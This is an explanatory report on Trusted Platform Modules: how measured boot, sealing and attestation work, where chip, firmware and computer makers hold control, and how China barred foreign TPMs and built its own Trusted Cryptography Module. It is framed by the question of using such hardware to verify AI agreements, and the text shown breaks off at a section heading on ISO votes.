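# China, Germany and foreign Trusted Platform Modules: the disputes and what they predict for AI verification

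## What a TPM does and who controls it

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor inside a computer. It stores cryptographic keys, records which software the computer started, and signs reports about that record. Some TPMs are separate chips on the circuit board, and others are protected programs within the main processor. Nearly all PC makers now fit one, and Microsoft requires one for Windows 11. Most users never deal with theirs directly, although it often unlocks an encrypted laptop disk at startup.

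Two governments have nonetheless objected to TPMs. China barred foreign-made TPMs in the 2000s. In 2013 German federal experts objected that Windows 8, combined with the new TPM 2.0 standard, took control away from the computer's owner. Similar hardware now figures in proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements, where one state would have to trust reports from equipment made by another. How far the objections hold depends on what a TPM can do and who controls it.

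The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) produces the standard. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded this industry consortium in 2003 to succeed an alliance formed in 1999. Version 1.2 of the TPM specification became an international standard in 2009, according to TCG's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification*. It tied the chip to two algorithms (RSA for public-key cryptography, SHA-1 for hashing) and put a single tree of keys under one owner password. TPM 2.0 allows many algorithms and divides control among three parties, one of which is the computer's firmware, the built-in code that runs before the operating system. It also dropped the set-up step that 1.2 needed before applications could use the chip, and it is not backward compatible. The earliest revision in TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2013, and the current one, version 185, from March 2026.

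### From power-on to a signed report

When a PC is switched on, its processor starts at a fixed place, in a short piece of firmware that the computer's maker put there. Before this firmware starts the next component, it computes a hash of that component and sends it to the TPM. The hash, called a "measurement", is a fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function) that comes out completely different if a single bit of the component changes. Each component measures the next one in the same way before starting it, up to the operating system. A malicious boot loader can send false measurements of everything that comes after it, but the TPM already holds the boot loader's own measurement before the boot loader runs.

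The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers, of which a PC's TPM has at least 24. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one. Under Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a register changes in only two ways: a reset, which for the registers that record the boot normally takes a restart of the machine, or an operation called Extend:

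new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. Each value therefore depends on every measurement so far and on their order, and one short register can cover any number of measurements.

A toy version replaces the hash with the rule new = (10 × old + measurement) mod 97, where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 0. If three components have the measurements 12, 34 and 56, the register goes to 12, then 57 (the remainder of 154), then 44 (the remainder of 626). If someone alters the middle component slightly, so that it measures 35, the register goes to 12, 58 and 54 instead. Starting the original components in a different order (34, 12, 56) also changes the final value, to 84.

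Real TPMs use a cryptographic hash instead of this toy rule. With the toy rule, an attacker who has altered the middle component can still get 44 by sending 46 as the last measurement instead of 56, because 10 × 58 + 46 is again 626. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating input for SHA-256.

A reader cannot tell from the final value alone which software ran, so the firmware also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection, because anyone can run its entries through the Extend formula and check whether the result matches the value in the TPM.

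One use of the registers is local. The owner, or the operating system on the owner's behalf, can have the TPM encrypt a secret and release it only when chosen registers hold given values. This is sealing, and disk encryption such as Microsoft's BitLocker relies on it. In the toy example, a disk key sealed to 44 comes out after the normal boot and stays locked after the boot that ended at 54. (A harmless firmware update changes the value too, which is one reason to keep a recovery key somewhere else.)

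The other use, attestation, involves a relying party: whoever reads the TPM's report and acts on it, for instance a company deciding whether to let a laptop onto its network. It goes roughly like this:

1. The relying party sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using an attestation key whose private half it does not reveal. Every genuine report begins with a fixed four-byte marker, and the TPM will not use this key on outside data that begins with the same bytes, so software on the computer cannot get a forged report signed.
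3. The relying party checks the signature, and checks through a chain of certificates that the key belongs to a real TPM.
4. It replays the log, compares the result with the signed values, and decides whether it accepts the software in the log.

The certificates in step 3 lead back to the manufacturer. Each TPM derives a unique endorsement key from a large random seed it holds, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the public half of that key. Signing every report with this one key would let relying parties pool their records and track the machine, so a certificate authority usually certifies a separate attestation key for signing reports. Before certifying it, the authority checks the manufacturer's certificate and encrypts a challenge that only the holder of the endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM returns the answer only if the attestation key is loaded in the same TPM.

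Almost all of this depends on the manufacturer's certificate. The Trusted Computing Group points out that an endorsement key no trusted body has certified is no better than a key anyone could generate in software. Without the certificate, a program imitating a TPM could report 44 after any boot.

A genuine TPM can also sign a false report, because it hashes and signs what the firmware sends it and never inspects the computer itself. If the firmware sends the measurement of a clean boot loader and then starts a different one, the signature will still be valid. TCG therefore provides for a second certificate, in which a certifying authority, typically the computer's maker, vouches that the TPM is properly attached to firmware that takes measurements. TCG calls the components that everyone has to trust without being able to check them "roots of trust", and writes that their "misbehavior is not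 detectable". The TPM supplies two of them, one for storing measurements and one for reporting them. The root of trust for measurement is outside the TPM, in the processor and the computer maker's first lines of code. TCG expects people to trust these components based on certificates and technical evaluation by competent experts. This is reasonable for a company buying laptops, but less obviously so for a state that distrusts the experts' government.

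### Recording and blocking

Nothing described so far stops a computer from starting bad software. TCG's stated philosophy is that a machine may enter any state, including insecure ones, as long as it reports that state accurately.

Secure Boot, a separate firmware function, blocks unapproved software when the computer starts. The firmware holds a list of approved keys and starts a component only if it was signed with one of them. A computer can have either Secure Boot or a TPM alone, but many have both, which is probably why people confuse them.

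The two designs differ in who judges the software. When the firmware starts any software it finds and records it, each reader of the record can judge the software by their own standards. But according to the Trusted Computing Group's analysis, the computer's maker remains the authority, no matter who wrote the software, if the firmware starts only software that matches a fixed expectation.

A TPM blocks no software on its own, but in practice it can still restrict an owner by giving other people a reliable basis for refusing service. Suppose a bank serves only computers whose TPM reports match an approved list. The owner can still start any operating system, but starting an unapproved one means losing access to the bank. Sealing can have the same effect, since the machine can't do anything useful while its disk key stays locked. How much a TPM restricts an owner depends on how many people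 use it to refuse service.

### A separate chip or part of the processor

A separate TPM chip has its own small processor and memory and is connected to the rest of the computer by a slow link on the circuit board. The computer can interact with the chip only by sending it commands and reading the answers.

A TPM can also run as code inside the computer's main chip. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the rules for PCs, describes two ways to do this. The code can run on a security co-processor on the same piece of silicon, or in a protected mode of the main processor, with a region of memory that ordinary software cannot reach. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have all made firmware TPMs, which look much the same to an operating system as a separate TPM chip.

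Separate TPM chips usually have better physical protection against someone who opens the package, but their wiring is exposed. In 2021 the Dolos Group, a security company, read a disk-encryption key as it travelled from the TPM across a laptop's circuit board, and used it to decrypt the disk. A TPM inside the processor has no exposed wiring to tap, but it depends on the processor's isolation working as intended.

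Who supplies the TPM matters more for disputes between states. A government that distrusts foreign TPM chips can ask for a domestic chip on an otherwise imported board. When the TPM is in the processor's firmware, there is no separate chip to replace, and the processor's maker also makes the TPM. If updates to that TPM's firmware don't follow the standard method, TCG leaves their security to the computer's manufacturer.

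### Five places where someone else can hold power

A TPM's owner depends on others for the manufacturer's key and certificate, the chip's firmware, the choice of algorithms, the list of approved boot keys, and the ability to turn the chip off. A dishonest supplier could abuse each of these in a different way.

A separate TPM has no network connection, and in TCG's design it acts only on commands and signals from the host. It has no specified means of reading the computer's main memory or disk. To get the owner's data out, a dishonest supplier would need help from another part of the machine, or a hidden weakness in something the owner gives out anyway. A TPM in processor firmware is much closer to the owner's data, but a processor maker willing to abuse that position could do so without any TPM.

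#### The manufacturer's key and certificate

A manufacturer that kept a copy of the seed could recompute a TPM's endorsement key later. More simply, it could issue a certificate for a key that exists only in software. Either way it could produce reports of a clean boot from a machine that never had one, and the relying party would find every signature in order. It could also withhold certificates from customers it disliked, whose computers would then fail other people's checks. (The 2025 draft for PCs leaves it to TPM makers whether to install certificates at the factory at all.)

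A forged report deceives the relying party. The endorsement key does not open the owner's sealed secrets, because these depend on a different seed, which the TPM replaces when someone clears it for a new owner. With the firmware's authorization, someone can also replace the endorsement seed, but the manufacturer's certificate then no longer matches the endorsement key.

#### The chip's firmware

This is where a dishonest supplier could do the most harm to an owner. Its code could answer a secret command by releasing sealed keys, or sign register values that the TPM never held. It could also generate numbers that look random but that the supplier can predict. The supplier could then work out the owner's private key from the public key, which the owner publishes in the normal way, so no data would have to leave the machine by a hidden route. In 2017, researchers disclosed an accidental weakness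 of roughly this kind in chips from the German maker Infineon.

Inspecting a TPM gives only limited assurance that its firmware is harmless. TCG lets manufacturers add their own commands, within limits, and asks that evaluators examine them. It defines a command for reading out the firmware, but manufacturers don't have to support it, and the firmware under suspicion would produce the copy. A supplier can also replace harmless firmware after the evaluation, because TPMs that allow updates will install any update with the right authorization. The supplier could not read documents, log keystrokes or alter the operating system through the TPM's firmware alone. An owner who keeps no keys in the TPM and takes no random numbers from it has little to lose from malicious firmware.

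#### The choice of algorithms

Separate profiles for each type of device, rather than the general TPM 2.0 standard, prescribe the set of algorithms. A TPM may implement only algorithms to which TCG has assigned an identifier. The 2025 draft of the PC profile requires RSA with 3,072-bit keys, AES, SHA-256, two elliptic curves from the US standards agency NIST, and newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It bans SHA-1 and makes China's national algorithms optional.

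Someone with enough influence over such a list could favour an algorithm with a weakness that only they knew how to exploit, and every compliant chip would carry it. But they could not stop cryptographers everywhere from studying the algorithm, and the same weakness would be in their own government's computers. Exclusion seems the more ordinary risk. If a country's law requires an algorithm that a chip lacks, buyers there cannot lawfully use the chip, even if it is trustworthy.

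#### The list of approved boot keys

This list is part of Secure Boot, and the computer's maker normally fills it at the factory. Anyone who can edit the list can block the owner's preferred operating system, even if it used to start. The firmware will also start a malicious boot loader if someone who holds an approved key has signed it.

A supplier that controls only the TPM can do none of this, and removing the TPM would not give the owner control of the list. The TPM also provides a partial check on abuse. Firmware that works correctly would measure the malicious boot loader like any other component, and anyone who checked the record would find its fingerprint there.

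#### The off switch

TPM 2.0 sorts its keys into separate hierarchies, each with its own authorization and its own logical on/off switch. One belongs to the computer's firmware, one to the owner, and one to a "privacy administrator", often the same person as the owner, who controls use of the endorsement key. The Trusted Computing Group gives the firmware overall control of the TPM, including whether the owner and privacy administrator can use it at all.

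The owner can switch off the part of the TPM that holds the owner's keys, but it comes back on at the next full restart, and only the firmware can turn it on sooner. The firmware's own part is also on at every start, and the computer's maker decides whether anyone can stop the firmware from using the TPM. TCG presents this constant availability as a convenience for application developers, who can count on the TPM's commands whenever a TPM is present. An owner who wants the TPM off permanently has to ask the computer's maker for a setting that the standard does not guarantee.

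With this control, a dishonest computer maker could keep a TPM running against the owner's wishes. It could also disable the owner's part so that a sealed disk key cannot be retrieved, or clear the TPM, which makes everything sealed in it permanently unreadable. It could not read those secrets this way, because in TCG's design authority over the hierarchies gives no access to the keys and data that users keep in them. A TPM that stays on still receives measurements at every boot, but it issues a signed report only when software on the computer requests one.

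## How China barred foreign TPMs, 1999 to 2007

In early 1999, four years before the Trusted Computing Group existed, Intel gave each Pentium III processor a unique serial number that software could read. According to MicroDesign Resources (1999), a chip industry publisher, users had to tell their browser whether they trusted a website. If they said yes, the site could download a small program that could read the number. Privacy groups worried that websites would share these numbers and build detailed profiles of people.

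The Chinese government saw a risk to the state. Its Ministry of Information Industry told computer makers to disable the Pentium III's serial number and barred government computers with the chip from connecting directly to the internet, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website. Intel spokesperson Howard High said that, as far as he knew, the Chinese government could still buy Pentium III systems with the serial number disabled, Tech Monitor reported.

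*Trusted Computing*, a 2008 study by the consultancy WIK-Consult for Germany's economics ministry, is probably the most detailed account of what followed. It describes the serial number as a shock that convinced Chinese leaders they needed trustworthy technology of their own. It also describes a much harsher reaction, in which the government supposedly disconnected all PCs in the administration and the military from the internet and, in the following years, shut Intel and especially Microsoft out of public tenders worth several billion dollars.

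WIK gives no source for either claim, and other reports suggest the restrictions were milder. The ministry's notice restricted computers with one model of processor. A newspaper reported that government departments had to use domestic systems instead of Windows 2000, but the ministry denied having announced any ban, according to *Microsoft*, Linux Today's summary of a *Financial Times* story. WIK may still be right about the outcome, because a supplier can lose many tenders without a formal ban. But the figure of several billion needs better support.

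Like the serial number, a TPM's endorsement key is unique to each chip. The similarity probably made Chinese officials more suspicious of the TPM when it arrived, although a TPM gives its owner much more control over who sees the identifier.

After 1999 the government funded projects to make every key part of a computer in China, from firmware and circuit boards to servers and operating systems. It also followed Western work on trusted computing closely. Two Chinese companies, Lenovo and Sinosun, joined TCG with state approval. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded Lenovo in 1984, and it became the world's third-largest PC maker after taking over part of IBM's business. Lenovo had a seat on TCG's board. Sinosun was a smaller security specialist.

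### Encryption as a state secret

On 7 October 1999 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 273 on commercial cryptography. The current version, *商用密码管理条例* (2023), defines commercial cryptography as technology, products and services for encrypting or authenticating information that is not a state secret. But the 1999 order treated the encryption itself as a state secret and put it under special control (Conventus Law, 2019).

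The order was very broad, judging by the summary in *People's Republic of China* (Koops 2013), an entry in a survey of the world's cryptography laws. Importing or exporting an encryption product required a licence. Only designated manufacturers could make encryption products, and they needed approval for each type and model, including its key length. Nobody could distribute foreign encryption products, and people could not use them or products they had developed themselves. The order exempted only foreign embassies and consulates, and everyone else who used encryption had to register by 31 January 2000.

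This would have covered a large share of ordinary computers and phones, but the government soon retreated. In early March 2000 the commission in charge of encryption told US business groups in a letter that the order applied only to specialised hardware and software for which encryption and decoding were "core functions". Mobile phones and web browsers were therefore exempt. The commission added that companies did not have to deposit copies of their keys with the state. The retreat was probably a response to threats that foreign investment would dry up, according to Linux Today's *China eases crypto restrictions*, which passed on a report from *The Register*.

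It was unclear how much protection the letter gave. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, says industry had relied on the "core function" test since 2000. But to Koops, the letter seemed to apply only to products from before 2000, with all later ones needing a licence.

Even if the test did apply, its result for a TPM depended on whether the regulator looked at the whole laptop or the chip alone, and the rules left that choice to the regulator. A laptop is not primarily an encryption device, so a regulator who looked at the whole laptop could treat the TPM like the encryption in a browser. The chip alone, however, does little except handle keys, hashes and signatures.

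### Rules for every stage of a product's life

The regulator was the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) describes as the main central agency for encryption. It belongs to the State Cryptography Administration, the later name of the commission that wrote the letter in 2000. From 2005 to 2007 the regulator issued separate rules for research, manufacture, sale and use. WIK summarises them as follows:

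- **Research (2005):** only organisations that OSCCA had selected could develop commercial encryption products, and they could not employ foreign nationals.
- **Manufacture (2005):** only companies that OSCCA had selected could make them.
- **Sale (2005):** dealers needed a state licence, and nobody could sell products that foreign countries had developed and manufactured.
- **Use (2007):** Chinese organisations, companies and citizens could use only products that OSCCA had licensed.

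The State Cryptography Administration's *国家密码管理局关于废止和修改部分管理规定的决定* (2017), a decision that dismantled much of the system, supports this outline. It repealed the sales rules, which it dates to 11 December 2005, and the rules on use, which it dates to 24 March 2007. It also rewrote the article that had limited research to units designated by the Administration, and removed the word "designated" from the manufacturing rules.

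In practice, only Chinese or Chinese-owned companies could be certified to develop, make or sell encryption products, according to ECIPE, a think tank that keeps a database of trade barriers. A foreign TPM maker therefore could not qualify by submitting its chip for testing. Setting up a Chinese subsidiary did not help either, because the exclusion also covered foreign-owned companies incorporated in China.

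OSCCA had granted about 300 licences for selling encryption products by the time of WIK's study. Three were for TPMs, and they went to Lenovo, Sinosun and Jetway, a company that Wuhan University had set up with local institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. WIK thinks OSCCA granted so few TPM licences mainly because it wanted tight control, but also because three suppliers seemed enough for competition.

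### HP and Dell in 2006

Meanwhile TPMs were becoming common in business computers. TechNewsWorld reported that the market researcher IDC expected shipments of computers with TPMs to grow from 8 million to 20 million in one year, with Dell supplying much of the volume.

In April 2006 Chinese officials disclosed that Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Dell were selling PCs in China with foreign TPMs, probably in breach of OSCCA's rules. Further inquiries showed that the two companies also gave customers the software to activate the chips, which made it harder to describe the TPM as an unused part that came with an imported circuit board.

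HP and Dell argued that the TPM could only identify users and could not encrypt anything. This was partly true, since in disk encryption the TPM only protects the key and the main processor normally encrypts the data. But protecting the key also involves encryption, and the industry advertised TPMs for use in encryption. Clain Anderson, a security director in IBM's PC division, told TechNewsWorld that TPMs could do local file encryption, with the decryption keys stored in the chip. Help Net Security's *New Dell computers with TPM chips and bundled security software* describes the TPM in several Dell models as hardware that holds keys for encryption.

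The argument also had a legal weakness, at least under the current wording of the State Council's rules. Their definition of commercial encryption covers authentication, so a chip that only identified users could still count as a commercial encryption product.

Chinese scientists and market research firms also rejected the companies' argument, though WIK reports that these critics were mainly concerned about commercial effects. They described products with TPMs as a threat to Chinese industry and demanded stricter regulation. The *Herald of China Hi-Tech Industries* published an article that month titled "Stop the Foreign Firms' Fraud!" in WIK's translation.

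OSCCA then decided that a TPM was a commercial encryption tool. HP and Dell stopped selling their PCs with TPMs in China. Sony and Asus instead offered PCs with TPMs from Sinosun. Intel and Microsoft eventually helped Lenovo and Sinosun test whether their chips worked with other products. WIK says that the two US companies hoped to protect or expand their position in the Chinese market.

WIK mentions no claim that anyone had found, or even looked for, a backdoor in the HP or Dell machines. The objection to the chips was that they were foreign encryption products. They may not have been American. WIK does not name their maker, but it notes elsewhere that several HP notebook series used chips from Infineon, a German company.

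### When the ban began and whom it bound

Some accounts date the ban to 2006 and others to 2007. WIK's own dates are slightly inconsistent. It dates the news about HP and Dell to April 2006 in one passage and to mid-2006 in another. In the second passage, it places a ban on putting foreign TPMs into Chinese hardware "only a few months later", but the rule cited for that ban is from 2007.

WIK also says that a new order barring Chinese users from using foreign encryption products came out shortly after OSCCA's decision on the TPM. The newspaper report it cites is dated 15 March 2006, before the HP and Dell affair began. The year could be a misprint for 2007, but even then the report would have appeared nine days before the official date of the rules on use. ECIPE's database gives 2007 as the year OSCCA began to treat TPMs as core encryption products. It lists smartcards for banking, transport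 and other uses alongside them, so the change was not aimed at TPMs alone.

The most plausible sequence is this:

1. In October 1999 the State Council forbade the distribution and use of foreign encryption products in general. The letter of March 2000 then left it unclear whether this applied to a chip inside a PC.
2. In December 2005 the sales rules repeated the prohibition for sellers.
3. In spring 2006 OSCCA decided that the TPM was an encryption product. HP and Dell withdrew their machines.
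4. On 24 March 2007 the rules on use spelled out the prohibition for Chinese users. Separate rules for foreign organisations and individuals came out on the same day.

So 2006 is the better date for when foreign TPMs disappeared from the shops, and 2007 for when all the rules were in place. WIK cites only general rules on encryption products as the basis for the ban, and no law specific to the TPM.

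Under the ban, foreign and foreign-invested companies could not make or sell TPMs in China. Local computer makers could not build foreign TPMs into their products, and Chinese organisations, companies and citizens could not use foreign TPMs, regardless of who sold the computer.

Foreign individuals and companies, including foreign-invested ones, could still apply to use foreign encryption products if they had a legitimate business need and the use would not harm China's security, according to Inside Privacy's *China Revises Proposals on Regulation of Commercial Encryption*. For hardware, they needed both an import permit and a use permit. On paper, a German company's Shanghai office could therefore bring in laptops with German TPMs, but a Chinese competitor could not. It is unclear how often the regulator granted these permits.

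Foreign computers also remained legal if they had no foreign TPM. HP and Dell withdrew only their models with TPMs, and Sony and Asus could sell PCs with TPMs as long as the chips were Chinese.

### Chinese chips on the TCG standard

From 2005 to 2007 China had domestic chips that followed version 1.2 of TCG's TPM standard, and WIK reports that OSCCA used the same version to test TPMs made in China. People often describe this episode as China rejecting the TPM standard in favour of its own, but that description better fits the years after China introduced its Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

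| Chip | Made by | Followed TCG 1.2? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPMs in HP and Dell PCs | Foreign suppliers | Yes, as far as is known | Off the market in 2006 |
| Hengzhi | Lenovo | Yes, though some accounts disagree | Licence from OSCCA |
| Sinosun's TPM | Sinosun | Yes | Licence, and wide use |
| Jetway's TPM | Jetway | No | Licence, but no known customers |

The Chinese companies got licences whether or not their chips followed the standard, while the foreign suppliers were shut out in spite of it. If OSCCA had objected mainly to the standard, it should have refused Lenovo and Sinosun and welcomed only Jetway. The country of origin explains the results much better. (It is a little odd that OSCCA tested against version 1.2 and still licensed Jetway's chip. Perhaps conformity was something it checked for but did not require.)

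The entry for Lenovo is the least certain. WIK says that Hengzhi, which came out in 2005, was fully compatible with version 1.2. According to other accounts, the chip did not follow TCG's specifications and had no public specification of its own as late as September 2006. Without one, outsiders could not easily check whether the chip was compatible, but the lack of a public specification does not show that it was incompatible.

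Indirect evidence also supports WIK's account. Lenovo sat on TCG's board and wanted its computers to work with foreign products as far as possible, and Intel and Microsoft helped to test its chip. Some of the disagreement may come from people confusing Hengzhi with Lenovo's later chips. But WIK seems to have relied on the trade press and company material on this point, and it cites no independent test. Its account is more likely to be right for 2005, but not by enough to base much on Hengzhi alone.

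Sinosun's chip also came out in 2005, and WIK reports that it was confirmed to conform to version 1.2 and to work with Intel's and Microsoft's products. Other Chinese PC makers were wary of Lenovo's Hengzhi chip, presumably because Lenovo competed with them, whereas they saw Sinosun as a niche supplier. A few months after Hengzhi appeared, the PC maker Tongfang introduced a computer with Sinosun's TPM, and the other relevant manufacturers followed. WIK, citing Sinosun's own website, says the company's chips were on most motherboards for the Chinese market.

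Jetway took the opposite approach and wanted to redevelop everything, from the hardware and firmware to the operating system and applications, so that the result would be "truly trustable". It had shown its first chips in mid-2004, before either competitor. The Chinese military was interested, and Jetway expected orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the company admitted it was hard to win the confidence of Chinese partners and users, and WIK knew of no company that used Jetway's TPMs.

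These differences made it hard to agree on a national policy. The China Trusted Computing Group, with about 120 members from ministries, universities and industry, started work in January 2005 to set common goals and coordinate the companies. Lenovo wanted as much compatibility with foreign products as possible. Jetway, in consultation with the government, chose to be incompatible. Sinosun thought the group should first make progress on the standards. The group failed to produce a binding timetable, although experts told WIK that the events of 2006 had probably led it to step up its efforts.

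Some experts in China favoured working with TCG because they thought a completely separate technology made little economic or political sense. Others wanted China to make all the important security technology itself, above all the root of trust. WIK expected a compromise in which China would adopt most of the TCG standard and develop only a small part itself. It also described a "double strategy" in which China prepared incompatible standards for domestic use while taking part in TCG so that its companies could compete abroad. The compromise is closer to what happened with the licensed chips of 2005 to 2007, since only Jetway's was incompatible and hardly anyone was buying it.

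### Trusted computing by government order

While China was keeping foreign TPMs out, it was also making its own institutions use trusted computing. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security introduced a scheme that sorted the country's information systems into five levels by how much damage their failure could do. Fuller rules followed on 22 June 2007 (DigiChina's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security*, 2007). WIK reports that systems at levels 3 to 5 needed certification and monitoring and had to use specified protections, of which trusted computing was an important part. The ministry inspected level 3 systems once a year and level 4 systems twice a year. This supervision covered sectors including government, banking, telecoms, energy, hospitals and schools.

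According to ECIPE, systems at level 3 and above could contain only products from Chinese information security companies, with Chinese intellectual property in the key components. An institution with such systems therefore had two reasons to buy a Chinese TPM. The government also planned for all administrative offices and the military to use only computers with trusted computing technology by 2010.

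Most of the market came from these requirements. WIK cites an estimate of about five million "secure" PCs for 2008, worth around €800 million in total. About 70% of the demand was from the public sector. WIK divides this into 60% for government offices and 10% for the military, apparently as shares of the whole market, which would mean roughly 3 million and 500,000 machines. (The total comes to only €160 per PC. This seems low for a complete computer, so it may count just the security equipment, or the estimate may simply be rough.)

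Large Chinese manufacturers sold such computers under the label "Safe PC", but their features varied a lot. All of them contained a TPM, and some cheaper models added little more than a fingerprint reader. Inspur, one of the manufacturers, complained that companies were often selling a concept rather than a product with defined features.

There was very little public argument about whether the chips might restrict their owners. WIK searched Chinese online media, forums and blogs and found practically no discussion of privacy or users' rights in relation to TPMs. The one partial exception was copy protection, which people saw as a way for Western companies to increase their market power. The search was limited, and Chinese citizens could not criticise government security policy freely, so some people may have had concerns that WIK did not find.

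The government wanted Chinese companies to make all the core technology, but gave processors and chipsets lower priority because Chinese companies were too far behind. In August 2007, for example, the state-owned manufacturer Great Wall introduced a computer in which every component except the processor was Chinese. It had a Sinosun TPM, a modified version of Linux and Great Wall's own hardened disk. The Chinese TPM therefore still depended on a foreign processor to start the record accurately.

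## China's own module and its partial return to the TPM standard

China issued specifications for its own security chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), in December 2007, nine months after the last of the rules that kept foreign TPMs out. The TCM does the same jobs as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. The December 2007 date comes from Embassy Beijing (2008), a leaked US diplomatic cable about Chinese security regulation.

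The US diplomats saw the TCM as one of several Chinese attempts to promote domestic standards, control sensitive technology and rely less on foreign suppliers. They were hardly neutral, since the cable is mostly about a US trade official's visit to Beijing to argue against another of these attempts. But their reading fits how China had treated TPMs until then.

In November 2012 the State Cryptography Administration issued *GM/T 0011-2012*, an industry standard for computers with a TCM. A companion standard, GM/T 0012, covers the commands that software sends to the module. China rewrote the companion in 2020 and updated the main standard in 2023 as *GM/T 0011-2023*. It was therefore still developing the TCM years after voting in 2015 to make TPM 2.0 an international standard.

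Lenovo's parent company Legend, the PC maker Tongfang and the chip maker Nationz helped draft a related Chinese standard, and all three have also been involved in products that follow TCG's standard.

### Chinese algorithms in a familiar design

*GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), the current interface standard, defines the TCM as a hardware module that performs cryptographic operations for the computer and has protected storage. Like TCG's design, the TCM has roots of trust for measurement, storage and reporting. The standard defines two of these as keys rather than components. For example, the root of trust for reporting is the module's own key, which has the same role as a TPM's endorsement key.

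The algorithms are where the two designs clearly differ:

| Job | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 in PCs | TCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing reports | RSA | RSA or a NIST elliptic curve | SM2 |
| Hashing software | SHA-1 | SHA-256 and others | SM3 |
| Encrypting stored keys | RSA | AES | SM4 |

SM3 and SM4 closely resemble the methods they replace. SM3 produces 32-byte values and processes each 64-byte block in 64 rounds, as SHA-256 does. But the rounds differ, so the two functions give unrelated values for the same file. SM4 encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a 16-byte key, as AES-128 does.

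SM2 is a family of elliptic-curve methods for signing, encrypting and agreeing on keys. As in ECDSA, the usual Western method for elliptic-curve signatures, the signer's private key is a secret number d and the public key is the point P = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. To sign a message with hash e, the signer picks a fresh secret number k and takes the horizontal coordinate x of the point kG. The two methods then combine these numbers differently, with all arithmetic modulo n, the number of points that G generates:

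SM2: r = e + x, s = (k − rd) / (1 + d)

ECDSA: r = x, s = (e + rd) / k

An SM2 signature is the pair (r, s). To check it, the verifier calculates the point sG + (r + s)P. Because P = dG, this point equals (s(1 + d) + rd)G, and by the formula for s, the expression in brackets equals k. The verifier has therefore recovered kG without learning k or d, and only needs to check that e plus the x-coordinate of kG equals r.

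For an example with small numbers (real values have about 77 digits), let n = 101, d = 7, e = 20 and k = 10, and suppose the coordinate x is 33. SM2 then gives the signature (53, 18). The check works because 18 + (53 + 18) × 7 = 515, which leaves a remainder of 10, the value of k, when divided by 101. ECDSA gives (33, 15) for the same key and message. Software that supports only ECDSA will therefore reject a valid SM2 signature.

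This was one of several reasons why a TCM and a TPM could not stand in for each other:

- TPM 1.2 had registers of exactly 20 bytes, the length of a SHA-1 value. An SM3 value does not fit in one.
- The first TCM had its own commands and message formats, so software for one chip could not operate the other.
- A relying party that did not know SM2 could check neither the signed report nor the module's certificate.

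Even if China had let foreign companies sell compatible modules, they could not have built them until the regulator published SM2 and SM3 in December 2010.

The 2020 version is much closer to the TPM. TPM 2.0 has a command called TPM2_Load, and the Chinese standard has TCM2_Load. The descriptions of several commands match almost word for word in translation, and so do some of the error messages. The second generation of the TCM looks like TPM 2.0 with Chinese algorithms in place of the usual ones. (The matching names do not prove that the underlying command codes also match, so a driver for one might still need changes to work with the other.)

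Meanwhile China worked on its computers' dependence on foreign processors for the first measurement, which a new algorithm could not solve. A national standard from 2021 describes a separate component, the trusted platform control module, which runs alongside the computing hardware and actively measures it instead of waiting for the firmware to send measurements. It relies on the TCM for cryptography. If it works as intended, the first measurement no longer depends on the processor's maker. But the processor still executes everything afterwards, and a malicious one could behave normally during the measurement and misbehave later.

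### How TPM 2.0 accommodates other countries' algorithms

TCG removed the main technical obstacle on its side with "algorithm agility". In TPM 2.0, commands and data structures refer to algorithms by 16-bit identifiers from a list that TCG keeps. The list includes RSA (0x0001), AES (0x0006) and SHA-256 (0x000B), as well as the Chinese algorithms SM3 (0x0012), SM4 (0x0013) and SM2 (0x001B). A separate list of elliptic curves includes both the SM2 curve and NIST's P-256.

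In a computer whose TPM has both sets, this works roughly as follows:

1. Software asks the TPM which algorithms it has, and the TPM returns their identifiers.
2. At startup, the firmware hashes each component once with SHA-256 and once with SM3. It extends the results into two separate sets of registers, called banks.
3. A relying party asks for a report on one bank, signed with a key of a particular type. The signed data include the identifier of the hash function, so the relying party knows how to replay the log.

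A Chinese ministry could therefore ask a machine for SM3 hashes signed with SM2, while a foreign supplier could ask the same machine for SHA-256 hashes signed using the P-256 curve. Each would need to trust only the algorithms it prefers.

A second bank can also create a security hole. If the SM3 bank is active but the firmware never sends measurements to it, its registers still hold their starting values when the operating system loads. Malicious software can then extend a false sequence of measurements into them and get a genuine TPM to sign the result. In 2021 Chris Fenner, a researcher at Google, disclosed that one of Microsoft's Surface tablets had this kind of flaw because it left registers in a bank unused. A computer's maker therefore has to support the Chinese algorithms in the firmware too, or switch off the SM3 bank.

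Agility also leaves the choice of algorithms to others. TCG's rules for PCs treat the Chinese set as an optional addition, so a chip with only that set would fail them. China's certification catalogue instead favours Chinese algorithms. It has an entry for TCMs, and the algorithms in certified products are expected to follow Chinese standards.

A manufacturer can put both sets of algorithms on one chip. The Nationz N32S035, a security chip for connected devices rather than a TPM, supports SM2, SM3 and SM4 as well as RSA and NIST curves. According to an attendee's blog, *Summary of 2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit*, a Chinese company also presented servers with Intel-type processors that supported both the TCM and TPM 2.0. Their trusted module was Chinese and certified by the national encryption authority. The blog seems to be the only evidence for the servers'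 dual support, and the blogger was a little sceptical of the company's account of its invention.

### The ISO votes of 2009 and 2015

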